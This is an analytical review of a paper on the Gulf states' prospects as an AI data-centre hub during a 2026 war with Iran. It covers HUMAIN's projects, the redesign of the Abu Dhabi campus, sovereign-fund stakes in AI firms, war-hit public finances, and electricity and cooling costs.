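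In the autumn of 2026 HUMAIN was still choosing builders for much of this. MEED reported in September that a contractor had won the infrastructure work for a 6 GW campus on an "early contractor involvement" basis, meaning the builder joins during the design stage (MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026)). In October an Egyptian and an Indian company jointly won a contract to build a data centre in Riyadh (MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026)). HUMAIN also invited bids for a 100 MW centre there, estimated to cost $1 billion, with an option to double its size (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)).

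The same month, HUMAIN expanded its agreement with the chip company Nvidia by 84 MW of computing, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Two other projects have a stated size: 100 MW on the Red Sea coast, and up to 50 MW that Amazon will offer in the kingdom's first "AI Zone", both due by 2028. Together with the Riyadh tender and the Nvidia deal, they total at most 334 MW, and less if some of the Nvidia chips are going into the same buildings. That is under a fifth of what HUMAIN plans for 2030. It has signed much larger agreements, including 500 MW with Elon Musk's company xAI and 1 GW with Cisco and AMD, but signing an agreement does not guarantee that the capacity will be built.

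One of HUMAIN's loans shows how long financing can take to follow an announcement. Alexander writes that in January 2026 the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund "provided $1.2 billion in financing" for the first 250 MW. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), the two sides signed a non-binding framework in January, and the first loans under it came in November. These are worth up to $667 million, a sum also reported in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). About $293 million is for chips, enough for roughly 25 MW. The other $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could supply up to 1 GW. Paying for the grid first is sensible because it can take years to build, but ten months after signing the framework, HUMAIN had loans for only about a tenth of the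 computing it was supposed to finance.

The state has also become less willing to pay for everything. PIF wants the companies it owns to draw less on state money, and HUMAIN is now looking for outside investors, as Hancock reports. This makes HUMAIN more dependent on investors who can refuse to fund it, but it is not the sudden reversal that Alexander warned of, since the company and its targets remain.

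### Hardening and relocation

Alexander expected the attacks to create interest in hardening, meaning anything that makes a site more difficult to damage. He mentioned anti-drone systems, stronger buildings and underground halls, which some developers were already considering because they are easier to cool. He also expected Saudi Arabia and Oman to gain at their neighbours' expense, because they are farther from Iran and had suffered fewer attacks. Within Saudi Arabia, he thought developers might prefer the Red Sea coast to Riyadh or the Gulf coast.

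He gives no prices. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and colleagues that features such as perimeter walls and server protection add about 5–7% to the cost of a data centre. That would be $1.5–2.1 billion for the $30 billion first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, or less if the percentage applies only to the buildings and not to the chips inside them. The company may have reason to make hardening sound affordable. Its estimate does not seem to include missile interceptors or tunnels, which could cost much more.

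Insurance may matter more than walls and panels, because the owner pays for it every year. The Next Web lists higher premiums among the costs that the war has added, and CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* asks what war-risk insurance looks like "at scale" and how a company's board could justify a ten-year commitment. Neither gives a price. If, hypothetically, an insurer charged 1% a year to cover a $30 billion site against war, the owner would pay $3 billion over ten years, more than the whole estimate for walls and panels. A Gulf government could carry the risk itself, but that would be a subsidy and would offset some of the advantage that cheap energy is supposed to provide.

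Alexander suggests that such defences may become a normal business cost everywhere. Even then, an owner in Spain would hardly need interceptors for ballistic missiles, so protection would still cost more in the Gulf.

The best test of his prediction about location is Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast that is part of Neom, the huge Saudi development project. He called the 1.5 GW data centre planned there the best placed in the kingdom to avoid attacks from either Iran or Yemen. HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt have since started building the first 100 MW, despite the war, and expect to finish it in 2028 (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)). But the project is far behind its original schedule. Under the February 2025 deal, all 1.5 GW was to be working by 2028, and the new plan has only a fifteenth of that by the same year. The war may explain some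 of the delay, though it began a year after the deal. Evidently, having land and permits does not always mean fast construction, even in a state-led project.

HUMAIN has not given up on Riyadh either. It was still inviting bids there in October, the month of the attacks on Saudi airports, perhaps because many of its Saudi customers are in the capital. A project in Oman gives Alexander's view a little more support. Yamna, a British company, plans a $1.3 billion AI data centre in Salalah, in the far south of the country, according to an October headline in MEED. But this is only one project, and Yamna may have chosen Salalah for reasons unrelated to Iran.

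### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE can hardly build farther from Iran, which lies just across the Gulf. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the government was revising its plan for the campus. The original design put all 5 GW on one site of 26 square kilometres. Four of the six said the project would now probably become a network of data centres spread across the country. The first phase would stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and the rest would be built at several other sites.

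The officials had begun their review soon after Iran's first attacks. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two of Reuters' sources confirmed the location, which had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war. The choice of site is a good example of the weakness that Alexander admits, because a handful of people could decide quickly and quietly where to put the country's largest AI project, and they put it near a military target.

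According to the same report, the new design includes interceptors against drones and missiles and equipment to jam their signals. It will probably include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup systems for power and cooling. Officials were also considering underground halls, and halls inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Alexander had foreseen most of these measures five months earlier, but he did not mention splitting up the campus, which changes the project more than any of the others.

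Spreading data centres across separate sites makes them less likely to fail together. Buildings on one campus may share a substation, a gas supply or a cable route, so a single hit can stop them all. Even so, AWS lost data centres in two countries within a day, and every part of the UAE is within Iran's range. Each new site also needs its own grid connection, backup systems and air defence. Chips that are training one model have to exchange data constantly, which is easier within one campus than between several. Inference is much easier to divide between sites, so a dispersed project would probably be better suited to answering users than to training the largest models.

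The mountains also have drawbacks. Most of the UAE is flat, and its mountains are in the northern and north-eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. Rock would protect the servers, but at least part of the cooling system would have to stay outside to release their heat, as would the power lines. The strikes on AWS showed that damage to such equipment alone can shut down a data centre.

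G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was going as planned, and that its details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This could be consistent with what the six sources said, because work on the first phase was continuing and a continuous review could lead to a new layout. Still, the sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and dates. In December Khazna was preparing the next phase at the original campus, which fits both accounts, since 800 MW of the first gigawatt has yet to be built there.

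### What foreign companies did while the war went on

Alexander argued that investors' confidence would depend on how the war ended. The main difference between his good and bad endings is the likelihood of another war, and an investor in a new data centre cares more about the next ten years than about past damage. If the chance of another war is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18%, but at 20% a year it is almost 90%.

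That risk is still high because the war isn't over. Iran and the United States were exchanging strikes again around the start of September, when Fattah and colleagues asked companies about their plans. If Alexander was right, foreign companies should have been holding back, at least from new commitments.

Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer with more than 1 GW in operation or development across Europe, the Middle East and Asia, paused all its Middle East investments after an Iranian missile or drone damaged one of its sites (Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*). Its case is informative because it had experienced an attack directly and had no Gulf government backing.

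In May, global investors, hyperscalers and AI developers were still backing Gulf data centres worth more than $80 billion, according to EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC*. Fattah and colleagues report that Microsoft confirmed its new Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November, and that one large private equity group was looking for Gulf data centres to buy and later sell at a profit. OpenAI told them it was making "good progress" in the UAE but said little else, and it had pulled back from other Stargate projects abroad. The first phase of the UAE campus is reportedly no longer called Stargate. That could be only a rebranding, but OpenAI's part in the project is less clear than it was in 2025.

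Amazon offered up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia shortly after July's satellite images showed damage to two of its data centres in Bahrain, which supported Iran's claims that month. Amazon has promised nothing so specific for Bahrain. This fits Alexander's suggestion that Saudi Arabia might gain from its neighbours' exposure. But the offer is small compared with the $5 billion partnership that Amazon and HUMAIN had announced. At Alexander's price of $10–20 billion per gigawatt, 50 MW would cost $0.5–1 billion.

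There is less evidence of companies moving out. AWS told its customers to run their work elsewhere, but only as an emergency measure. A fund manager told Semafor in March that investors were more interested in European data centres than the manager had expected (Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*), but that interest does not show that projects have moved. According to the same article, G42 has four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE. The Gulf's leading AI company can therefore grow without building at home, although it had been expanding abroad since long before the war.

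Alexander found no announced cancellations of domestic AI projects in the Gulf in the first weeks of the war, and the three flagship companies have announced none since. This offers limited reassurance, because a company with doubts about a project still being planned can wait instead of cancelling it. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data centre operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred. He said foreign investors were split between those going ahead "almost as intensely as before" and those preferring to wait.

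Construction has continued without the peace that Alexander thought confidence would need because Gulf rulers still control or influence most of what drew developers to the region before the war. His condition applies better to foreign companies, which matter more as the projects grow. Abu Dhabi can fill 200 MW with its own government and a few large customers, but filling 5 GW would take long-term commitments from companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. The AI investor Winston Ma warned in the Bloomberg report that the largest projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without those commitments.

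## Gulf money for AI

Companies that hesitate to build data centres in the Gulf may still want its money. Alexander lists surplus capital second among his seven enablers because building AI costs more than even the largest companies can easily finance, and few governments have as much to invest as those in the Gulf. But money is much easier to move than the other enablers. A fund in Abu Dhabi can invest in Texas as readily as at home, so the owners of Gulf wealth could become important in AI without the region becoming a hub.

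### Why AI companies need outside money

In February 2026, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year on data centres and other long-lived assets. Alexander notes that this was more than four times what they spent in 2023 and more than double what analysts had expected a year earlier.

Alexander writes that even these companies are struggling to raise the money they need and rely heavily on borrowing. He cites a JP Morgan forecast that companies will issue $1.5 trillion of bonds for AI over five years. Morgan Stanley expects another $800 billion from private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. OpenAI has less income to borrow against. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late 2025 that it had committed $1.4 trillion to data centres. Some of the money invested in the industry returns to the investors as sales, as it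 would in a possible $100 billion deal between OpenAI and Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI needs.

The Gulf states, by contrast, earn more abroad than they spend there in most years, and they invest the difference in other countries. Alexander calculates that $313 billion of capital left the region in 2024, equal to 13% of its GDP, and that recent years were similar.

Much of the accumulated wealth is in sovereign wealth funds. Roll (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*, counts five Gulf funds among the world's largest and most active: Saudi Arabia's PIF, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), and three from Abu Dhabi (the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), Mubadala, and ADQ, which has since become part of a new fund). The funds invest oil revenue in assets that should still earn money when the oil runs out, and they give their governments influence abroad. Alexander puts the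 assets of all the Gulf funds at over $5 trillion. Arab Center Washington DC's *Protection or Vulnerability?* puts them at about $6 trillion, a third of it invested in the United States.

These sums are large, but the Gulf could not finance the AI boom alone. Even if the Gulf states put all of a year's capital exports into AI, the money would cover only about 48% of the $650 billion that the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. Those companies also have profitable businesses to borrow against. Gulf money matters more to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which have depended on investors to pay for their growth.

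### Stakes in AI companies

None of the Gulf funds publishes the size of its individual investments, so Alexander pieced them together from company announcements, regulatory filings and the funds' rough breakdowns by region. He estimates that ADIA could hold more than $50 billion of shares in the seven largest US technology companies if its American investments mirror the market. Such holdings do little to finance AI directly, because a fund that buys Nvidia shares on the stock exchange pays the previous owner, not Nvidia. They help indirectly by supporting the companies' share prices, which makes it easier for them to borrow.

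Private funding rounds are more useful to AI companies because the money goes to the company itself. Gulf funds have joined dozens of these rounds, usually investing between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars. The table shows how the valuations of three companies changed from when Gulf investors bought in to early 2026.

| Company | Gulf investor and date | Price then | Price in early 2026 |
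|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mubadala, March 2024 | About $30 a share | About ten times as much |
| OpenAI | MGX, October 2024 | $157 billion for the company | $830 billion |
| xAI | Funds from Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi, November 2024 | $50 billion for the company | $250 billion |

Saudi Arabia invested late in xAI, paying $3 billion for 1.2% in January 2026. Elon Musk's SpaceX bought the company soon afterwards at the same $250 billion valuation. The valuations of OpenAI and xAI overstate early investors' gains because part of any increase is money from later investors. Share prices are a better measure, and by share price Mubadala's $500 million investment in Anthropic had grown to about $5 billion.

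Alexander concludes that Gulf investors' combined holdings in the major AI companies are worth tens of billions of dollars. Even $50 billion would be under 1% of the funds' assets, so a crash in AI valuations would hurt the funds without ruining them. He thinks they would probably look for bargains, as they did when markets fell in 2020.

Alexander's figure for Mubadala's stake in Anthropic looks wrong. He writes that Mubadala paid $500 million for 5.3% of the company, which it bought from FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. But the CNBC report he cites is headed *FTX Estate Sells Majority Stake in Startup Anthropic for $884 Million*, and at the same price $884 million would have bought 9.4% of Anthropic. Press reports at the time put FTX's entire holding at about 8%, and it sold only part of that. Most likely, 5.3% was the total that FTX sold to its various buyers. Mubadala paid 57%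 of the $884 million, which would give it about 3% of Anthropic, a little over half the stake Alexander reports. The correction does not affect the gain in the share price.

The purchase also gave Anthropic no money, since the payment went to FTX's bankruptcy estate. Anthropic did not seek Gulf money directly until 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier objected on ethical grounds to working on AI with undemocratic countries. In a memo to staff explaining the change of policy, he wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that staying at the forefront of AI would be "substantially harder" without that money. QIA and MGX both invested later.

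This is Alexander's best evidence that money is scarce in AI, because Anthropic had a principled reason to refuse Gulf money and still decided it could not afford to. It is weaker evidence for a Gulf hub, because Alexander reports no promise by Anthropic to build or buy computing in the region in return, and a small stake gives an investor little power to demand one.

Some investments lead to business at home. Luma AI, an American company in which HUMAIN is a major investor, said it could move part of its inference to Saudi Arabia once Nvidia's chips arrived there. MGX owns part of OpenAI, which is a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus. But a fund that only wants a good return has no reason to insist that the companies it invests in do business in its home country. Mubadala and the American firm KKR made fifteen times their money when they sold CoolIT, which makes liquid cooling for data centres,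 after three years.

### Data centres abroad

Gulf investors also own or finance data centres in other countries, sometimes on a larger scale than at home. In October 2025 MGX and the Kuwait Investment Authority joined a group that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator valued at $40 billion. Alexander puts Aligned's capacity at 5 GW, the same as that of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. Damac, a private developer in Dubai, has committed at least $20 billion to 2 GW of data centres in the United States. In France, MGX is a partner in a 1.4 GW campus that should cost about $10 billion.

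These three total 8.4 GW, about eight times what the whole Gulf had installed or under construction at the end of 2024, although Gulf investors will own only part of it. Kuwait has done little to build AI capacity at home, but its fund could still buy into one of the largest American operators. The war has made such investments more attractive by strengthening the case for spreading risk.

The Straits Times reported that the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres, and to cut its AI ties with China, in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology. If so, part of the UAE's foreign spending is a condition of building at home rather than an alternative to it. It still makes building in the Gulf more expensive, because each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi also requires investment abroad.

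### What the Gulf's own plans would cost

The two largest plans in the Gulf are the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia's target of 6.6 GW, a total of 11.6 GW. Alexander puts the cost at $10–20 billion or more per gigawatt, but the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is costing $30 billion. McKinsey, which he cites, projects that raising the world's AI capacity from 44 GW to 156 GW will cost $5.2 trillion, or about $46 billion for each added gigawatt, though some of that may pay for replacing old equipment.

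| Price per GW | Basis | Cost of 11.6 GW | Compared with 2024 capital exports of $313 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Bottom of Alexander's range | $116 billion | 37% of one year |
| $20 billion | Top of Alexander's range | $232 billion | 74% of one year |
| $30 billion | First gigawatt in Abu Dhabi | $348 billion | 1.1 years |
| $46 billion | McKinsey's projection | About $540 billion | 1.7 years |

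Chips probably explain much of the difference. The American and French investments above come to $7–10 billion per gigawatt, and companies that rent space in such buildings often bring their own servers. Alexander's range may therefore leave out many of the chips. An AI data centre needs them to run, so $30 billion is the safer figure for the Gulf's plans.

At that price, the two plans would cost slightly more than one year's capital exports. Spread over ten years, they would take about $35 billion a year, or 11% of the 2024 total. This supports Alexander, at least for a peacetime economy, and foreign partners should pay for part of the construction. But chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so the owners would have to replace many of them.

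However, the comparison overstates Saudi Arabia's ability to pay, because the six states do not pool their money. Before the war, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the UAE to run budget surpluses totalling $158 billion over five years. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the UAE's 5 GW campus would cost $150 billion, so the surpluses alone could just cover it. Saudi Arabia's 6.6 GW would cost $198 billion, but Alexander says the kingdom was already heading for a deficit of about 6% of GDP in 2026. It would have to borrow, sell assets or find partners.

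### What the war did to public finances

The largest loss comes from oil and gas that the Gulf states cannot ship through the Strait of Hormuz. When Alexander wrote, the closure was blocking about a third of Saudi Arabia's crude oil exports and all of Kuwait's. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Oman can export some or all of their oil by routes that avoid the strait, so they benefit when the shortage raises prices. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain have no sea route around the strait, so they do not benefit from higher prices for oil and gas they cannot ship.

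Iranian strikes also damaged a fifth of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied natural gas. Alexander expected the repairs to take at least three years, so Qatar would still be losing some revenue after the Strait of Hormuz reopened. Trade, transport and tourism have suffered, and governments face new costs for defence and perhaps for pipelines that bypass the strait.

Alexander made rough budget forecasts in March, and the IMF published new GDP forecasts in October. The country figures below come from EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026).

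| Country | Alexander on the 2026 budget | IMF on output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | Sizeable deficit | Down 16.7% |
| Qatar | Sizeable deficit | Down 15.6% |
| Bahrain | Sizeable deficit | Down 11.3% |
| UAE | Perhaps still a surplus | Down 3.9% |
| Saudi Arabia | Deficit, perhaps little changed by the war | Down 3.3% |

The IMF's output figures don't measure government revenue, and because they remove the effect of price changes, they exclude what exporters gain from higher oil prices. But they support Alexander's ranking, because the three countries for which he forecast sizeable deficits are the three whose economies are shrinking most. Sergie (2026), in *Gulf faces economic contraction nearly as acute as COVID shock*, singled out Oman as the exception, since it had reformed its economy before the war and has come through relatively unscathed.

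The outlook has become much worse since the paper appeared in April. That month, the IMF expected Kuwait's economy to shrink by just 0.6% and Bahrain's by 0.5%, and the GCC as a whole to grow by 2%. By October it was forecasting a 4.8% contraction for the GCC, as Salman (2026) reported in *From war shock to comeback*. Alexander could reasonably think in April that a ceasefire would limit the damage, but his reassurance about money applies to a shorter war than the one that followed.

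The IMF also expects a strong recovery, with the GCC growing by 9.1% in 2027. Growth rates from a low base can overstate a recovery. If Kuwait's economy shrinks by 16.7% and then grows by 17.1%, it will still be about 2.5% smaller than in 2025. Qatar's forecast growth of 18.8% would return its economy almost exactly to its 2025 size. The IMF assumes that the Strait of Hormuz will begin to reopen in March 2027 and that conditions will be close to normal by October. That assumption looked optimistic in early December, when tankers were under attack.

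Several Gulf governments had budget problems before the war. In December 2025 the IMF said that Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Saudi Arabia would eventually have to use some combination of spending cuts and revenue increases worth about 6–18% of non-oil GDP. Kuwait ran a deficit of $23.09 billion in the fiscal year that ended in March, although the war covered only the last month of it (Zawya, *Kuwait reports deficit of $23.09bln in FY 2025-2026, finance ministry says*).

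For Saudi Arabia, Alexander's forecast of a small net effect has held up fairly well. The credit rating agency Moody's said in October that long trade disruptions and extra spending had limited the improvement it had expected in the kingdom's finances, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Moody's* (2026). Moody's also thought that Saudi Arabia could protect its budget by changing its state investment priorities. That may be good for the kingdom's credit, but it does not guarantee funding for any particular AI project.

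Alexander also hoped that oil would stay expensive for some time after the strait reopened, which would help every exporter. But the brief improvement in June suggested that peace could cost exporters money in the short run. Oil prices fell after Iran and the United States signed their memorandum, and the research company BMI cut its forecast of the average 2026 price from $88 to $84 a barrel. It then raised its forecast of the Middle East and North Africa's combined budget deficit from 5.7% to 6.2% of GDP, according to Arab News' *MENA fiscal deficit forecast to narrow to 4.3% in 2027* (2026). That region includes many countries outside the Gulf, but the same trade-off applies to Saudi Arabia, which gains less than Kuwait from an open strait and loses more from a lower price.

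### Whether the reserves are large enough

Alexander's main answer to these problems is that the wealthier Gulf states have reserves "orders of magnitude larger" than any likely loss of revenue from the war, which implies at least 100 times larger. Arab Center Washington DC cites a United Nations estimate that losses from the war could approach $200 billion, and the funds' $6 trillion is about 30 times that.

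The IMF's forecasts allow a rough check. If $313 billion was 13% of the Gulf's GDP in 2024, that GDP was about $2.4 trillion. The difference between 2% growth and a 4.8% contraction in 2026 is then roughly $160 billion of output, and the reserves are 37 times as large. Governments would have collected only part of that output as revenue, so their revenue loss should be smaller. But it would have to stay below $60 billion for all six states together to be a hundredth of the reserves.

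The claim fits Abu Dhabi best. ADIA alone has about $1.2 trillion, enough to pay for the 5 GW campus eight times over, and the UAE's economy is shrinking much less than Kuwait's or Qatar's. Kuwait is also rich, but the claim fits it less well. ADIA is the largest Gulf fund, so Kuwait's holds less than $1.2 trillion, at most 52 times the deficit Kuwait ran in a mostly peaceful year. Bahrain has lower reserves than its neighbours, according to Arab News' *IMF identifies 6 buffers helping Gulf economies withstand oil shocks* (2026). By 9 March, Martin (2026) had warned in *Gulf’s $5 trillion funds face sharply different outcomes from conflict* against treating the region's wealth as a single pool.

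Comparing total wealth with one year's losses also overstates how freely the funds can spend. A fund can spend the cash its investments pay out without selling any of them. If the Gulf funds received 3% of their assets in cash each year, a hypothetical but modest rate, they would have $180 billion to spend. That is five times what the Abu Dhabi and Saudi plans would need each year. But it is slightly less than the UN's estimate of the losses, so covering all of those in one year would leave none of this cash for new investments. The funds could still sell assets, though some, such as stakes in private companies and unfinished projects at home, are hard to sell quickly.

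Alexander is right that the war cannot bankrupt the richest Gulf states, and probably right that their funds can help their governments and keep investing. He says less about the tradeoff between the two. When a government covers a deficit from its fund, it uses money that the fund might otherwise have invested in AI or something else.

Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf’s plans for life after oil* (December 2026) argues that the war is hastening both the world's shift to electricity and the fall in oil revenue, while straining the reserves that Gulf states had set aside to adapt to these changes. Alexander compares the reserves with a temporary loss, but if Chatham House is right, part of the loss will be permanent.

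How much wealth a state needs depends on whether it loses revenue once or every year. A fund of $6 trillion can easily absorb a single loss of $50 billion. But to replace $50 billion of oil revenue every year, a government that earns 4% on its investments would need $1.25 trillion invested, about a fifth of everything the Gulf funds own. The $50 billion is only an illustration, but a recurring loss on that scale could leave even a very rich state with little to spare.

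A faster decline in oil would also give Gulf rulers a stronger reason to invest in AI, as Alexander points out. But they would have less money to invest, and AI would need to replace oil revenue, which is a higher standard than it had to meet when the funds were investing a surplus. Nobody yet knows what an AI data centre in the Gulf will earn over ten years.

The IMF took a similar view in October. According to Salman, it said that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had sizeable buffers and could even relax their budgets if they had a credible plan for later years. But Fitzgerald (2026), in *IMF official says Iran war price shock buffers are narrowing*, reported that Jihad Azour, the IMF's director for the region, also said the buffers were finite and narrowing.

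### What the funds have done since March

The funds kept investing after the war began. AGSI reported that PIF, Mubadala and QIA together invested close to $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would set an annual record. However, the war began two thirds of the way through the quarter, and much of the money went into clean energy. The clearest AI investment came three weeks into the war, when MGX confirmed that it was joining OpenAI's last funding round before a planned stock market listing. Large deals take months to negotiate, so this one shows that MGX kept to a plan during the war, but it is weak evidence of what the funds would choose to buy after nine months of war.

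Gulf states also showed signs of caution. In March a Gulf official told Reuters that three Gulf states were reviewing how to use their funds' holdings to offset losses from the war, according to Arab Center Washington DC. Saudi Arabia has since kept its AI targets but asked HUMAIN to find more outside money. Alexander expected that countries with weaker finances might invest less in AI than they had planned in February. Such a reduction would be hard to see, because funds do not announce the deals they decide against.

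By September, the region was debating which spending to protect. In AGSI's *Future Gulf Economic Resilience in Energy, Infrastructure, and Influence*, Karen Young divided the Gulf's investments into "must have" and "nice to have", and wrote that governments will need to reduce many of the "nice to have" ones. She listed AI and the power sector among six priorities that remain essential, which supports Alexander's view that the war has not weakened the commitment to AI.

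The other priorities on her list are natural gas, oil storage abroad, pipelines, transport links and manufacturing, some of which are expensive. Aramco alone planned to invest $50–55 billion in 2026, about one and a half times the average annual cost of the Abu Dhabi and Saudi data centre plans. A pipeline that avoids Hormuz has an obvious return while the strait is unsafe because it restores lost exports, whereas a data centre earns nothing until it has chips and customers.

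## Electricity, cooling and undersea cables

Electricity is cheap in the Gulf, but the climate makes computers hard to cool. Nearly all the power a data centre uses turns into heat, and removing that heat takes more power. Alexander thinks the low price arguably makes up for the climate. The other physical advantage he lists is the region's position on international cable routes. Both advantages depend on equipment that Iran could attack.

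### Cheap, reliable and quick to expand

Most Gulf electricity comes from domestic gas, which governments have traditionally sold to power producers well below the market price. Some are now reducing this subsidy, but Alexander points out that the gas costs little to produce and remains cheap by international standards. Power from new renewable plants can be cheaper still. In October 2025 the Saudi state power buyer awarded contracts for a 1.4 GW solar plant at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the second-lowest price ever for solar power, and for a 1.5 GW wind farm at 1.3 cents, a record low for wind. He also cites the UAE's Barakah plant, the region's only nuclear power station. The 5.6 GW plant cost an estimated $28 billion, or $5 million per MW. The newest American reactor cost more than three times as much per MW.

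He uses "reliable" mostly to mean predictable. State-owned companies control most generation and distribution, and governments regulate prices, so a large customer can sign a long-term contract and know its price in advance. That is valuable to a data centre's owner, but it does not protect power stations from drone attacks.

His main example of speed is a solar plant that Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, began building in October 2025 and is due to finish in 2027. It combines 5.2 GW of panels with a battery that can store 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The original plan was to use its power to make hydrogen and ammonia for export, but most of it will now go to data centres.

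Solar panels alone cannot run a data centre, which needs power all night. Masdar's battery could supply 1 GW for 19 hours, so the plant could realistically deliver 1 GW around the clock. By day, the panels would power the data centre and charge the battery, which would take over at dusk. Supplying 1 GW for a full day takes 24 GWh, which the plant's 5.2 GW of panels would produce in about 4.6 hours at full output, plus a little longer to cover battery losses. A desert site can expect that much sun on most days, but after a day or two of heavy dust or cloud the data centre would need gas power from the grid. One such plant could supply a fifth of the 5 GW that Abu Dhabi plans for its AI campus.

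Data centres' demand for electricity is growing about as fast as Alexander expected. He relied on an International Energy Agency (IEA) scenario in which it rises by 15% a year until 2030. In its November 2026 outlook, the agency forecasts that it will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI causing about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, so the new forecast implies growth of nearly 16% a year.

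The outlook also supports his view that power is scarce elsewhere. The IEA found that slow grid connections are holding back data centres, and that projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support. A country that can connect a gigawatt within a few years therefore has an advantage. But the agency also lists shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, all of which Gulf developers need.

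### What a data centre would pay

A data centre would pay more for electricity than the record auction prices. An auction price is what a state buyer pays a developer for power at the plant, available only when the sun shines or the wind blows. The data centre also has to pay for the grid that carries the power and for the batteries or gas plants that fill the gaps. If it got a quarter of its electricity from a solar plant at 1.1 cents and the rest from other sources at 5 cents, the average would be about 4 cents before any grid charges, more than three and a half times the auction price.

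Cheap gas is harder to value because part of the low price is a subsidy. When a government sells gas to a power station for less than an export customer would pay, it gives up the difference, and a foreign data centre that buys the electricity gets some of the benefit. Qatar gives up less while it cannot ship its gas through the Strait of Hormuz, but it will give up more again when the strait reopens. Alexander's figures show that Gulf power is cheap to produce, but he quotes no tariff for data centres, so the figures do not show how much a foreign tenant would save.

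Even a large saving on electricity would be small next to the other costs. A 1 GW site running at full power uses 8.76 billion kWh a year, so a generous discount of 5 cents per kWh would save about $440 million a year. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is costing $30 billion. War insurance at the hypothetical 1% a year discussed earlier would cost $300 million and cancel more than two thirds of the saving. Delay would cost more, because if a finished $30 billion site had to wait a year for a grid connection, interest at 5% would come to $1.5 billion. Quick access to power is therefore worth more to an AI company than cheap power, provided the supply is secure.

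Public opposition is one of the main causes of delay to data-centre projects in the United States. Many Americans fear that data centres will raise their electricity bills, and Alexander cites evidence that they are right. Bloomberg found that prices had risen more sharply in areas with many data centres, such as northern Virginia. The Open Energy Outlook Initiative at Carnegie Mellon University concluded that data centres may raise prices by 8% nationally and by up to 25% where they are most concentrated. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition, local campaigns have blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth tens of billions of dollars. The issue has attracted politicians as different as Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed a national moratorium, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who wants communities to have the power to oppose construction.

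Gulf governments face no such campaigns. Consumers pay subsidised prices that don't rise when a data centre opens nearby, and political protest is rare. This is an advantage for developers who want to build quickly, but the state would have to pay for most of the extra power stations from budgets strained by the war, unless it charged data centres the full cost and gave up some of its price advantage.

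### Heat and water

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the standard measure of how much power a data centre uses for cooling and other overheads. It is the centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so lower is better and 1.0 is the minimum. Alexander cites Uptime Institute figures that put the average PUE at about 1.8 in the Gulf and 1.54 worldwide.

A data centre with 100 MW of computers would draw 180 MW at the Gulf's average efficiency and 154 MW at the world average. The Gulf site would need 17% more electricity (Alexander's figure is about 15%), so it would have to pay about 14% less per kWh to have the same bill. That looks achievable where power stations buy gas well below the market price, so he is probably right that cheap electricity can offset the cost of cooling.

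A discount doesn't help when the limit is the amount of power available. If the Abu Dhabi campus had 5 GW in total, including cooling, it could run about 2.8 GW of computers at a PUE of 1.8 and 3.2 GW at 1.54. The difference is more than twice the 200 MW that Khazna has just finished building there.

New AI sites should do better than these averages, which describe data centres already in operation. Alexander writes that liquid cooling, which uses piped liquid to carry heat away from the chips, can cut the power used for cooling by about 40%. If cooling accounted for all 80 MW of overhead in the Gulf example, this would lower the total from 180 MW to 148 MW. The real saving would be smaller, because some of the overhead is electricity lost in transformers and backup systems. Alexander also notes that Singapore became a data centre hub despite its heat.

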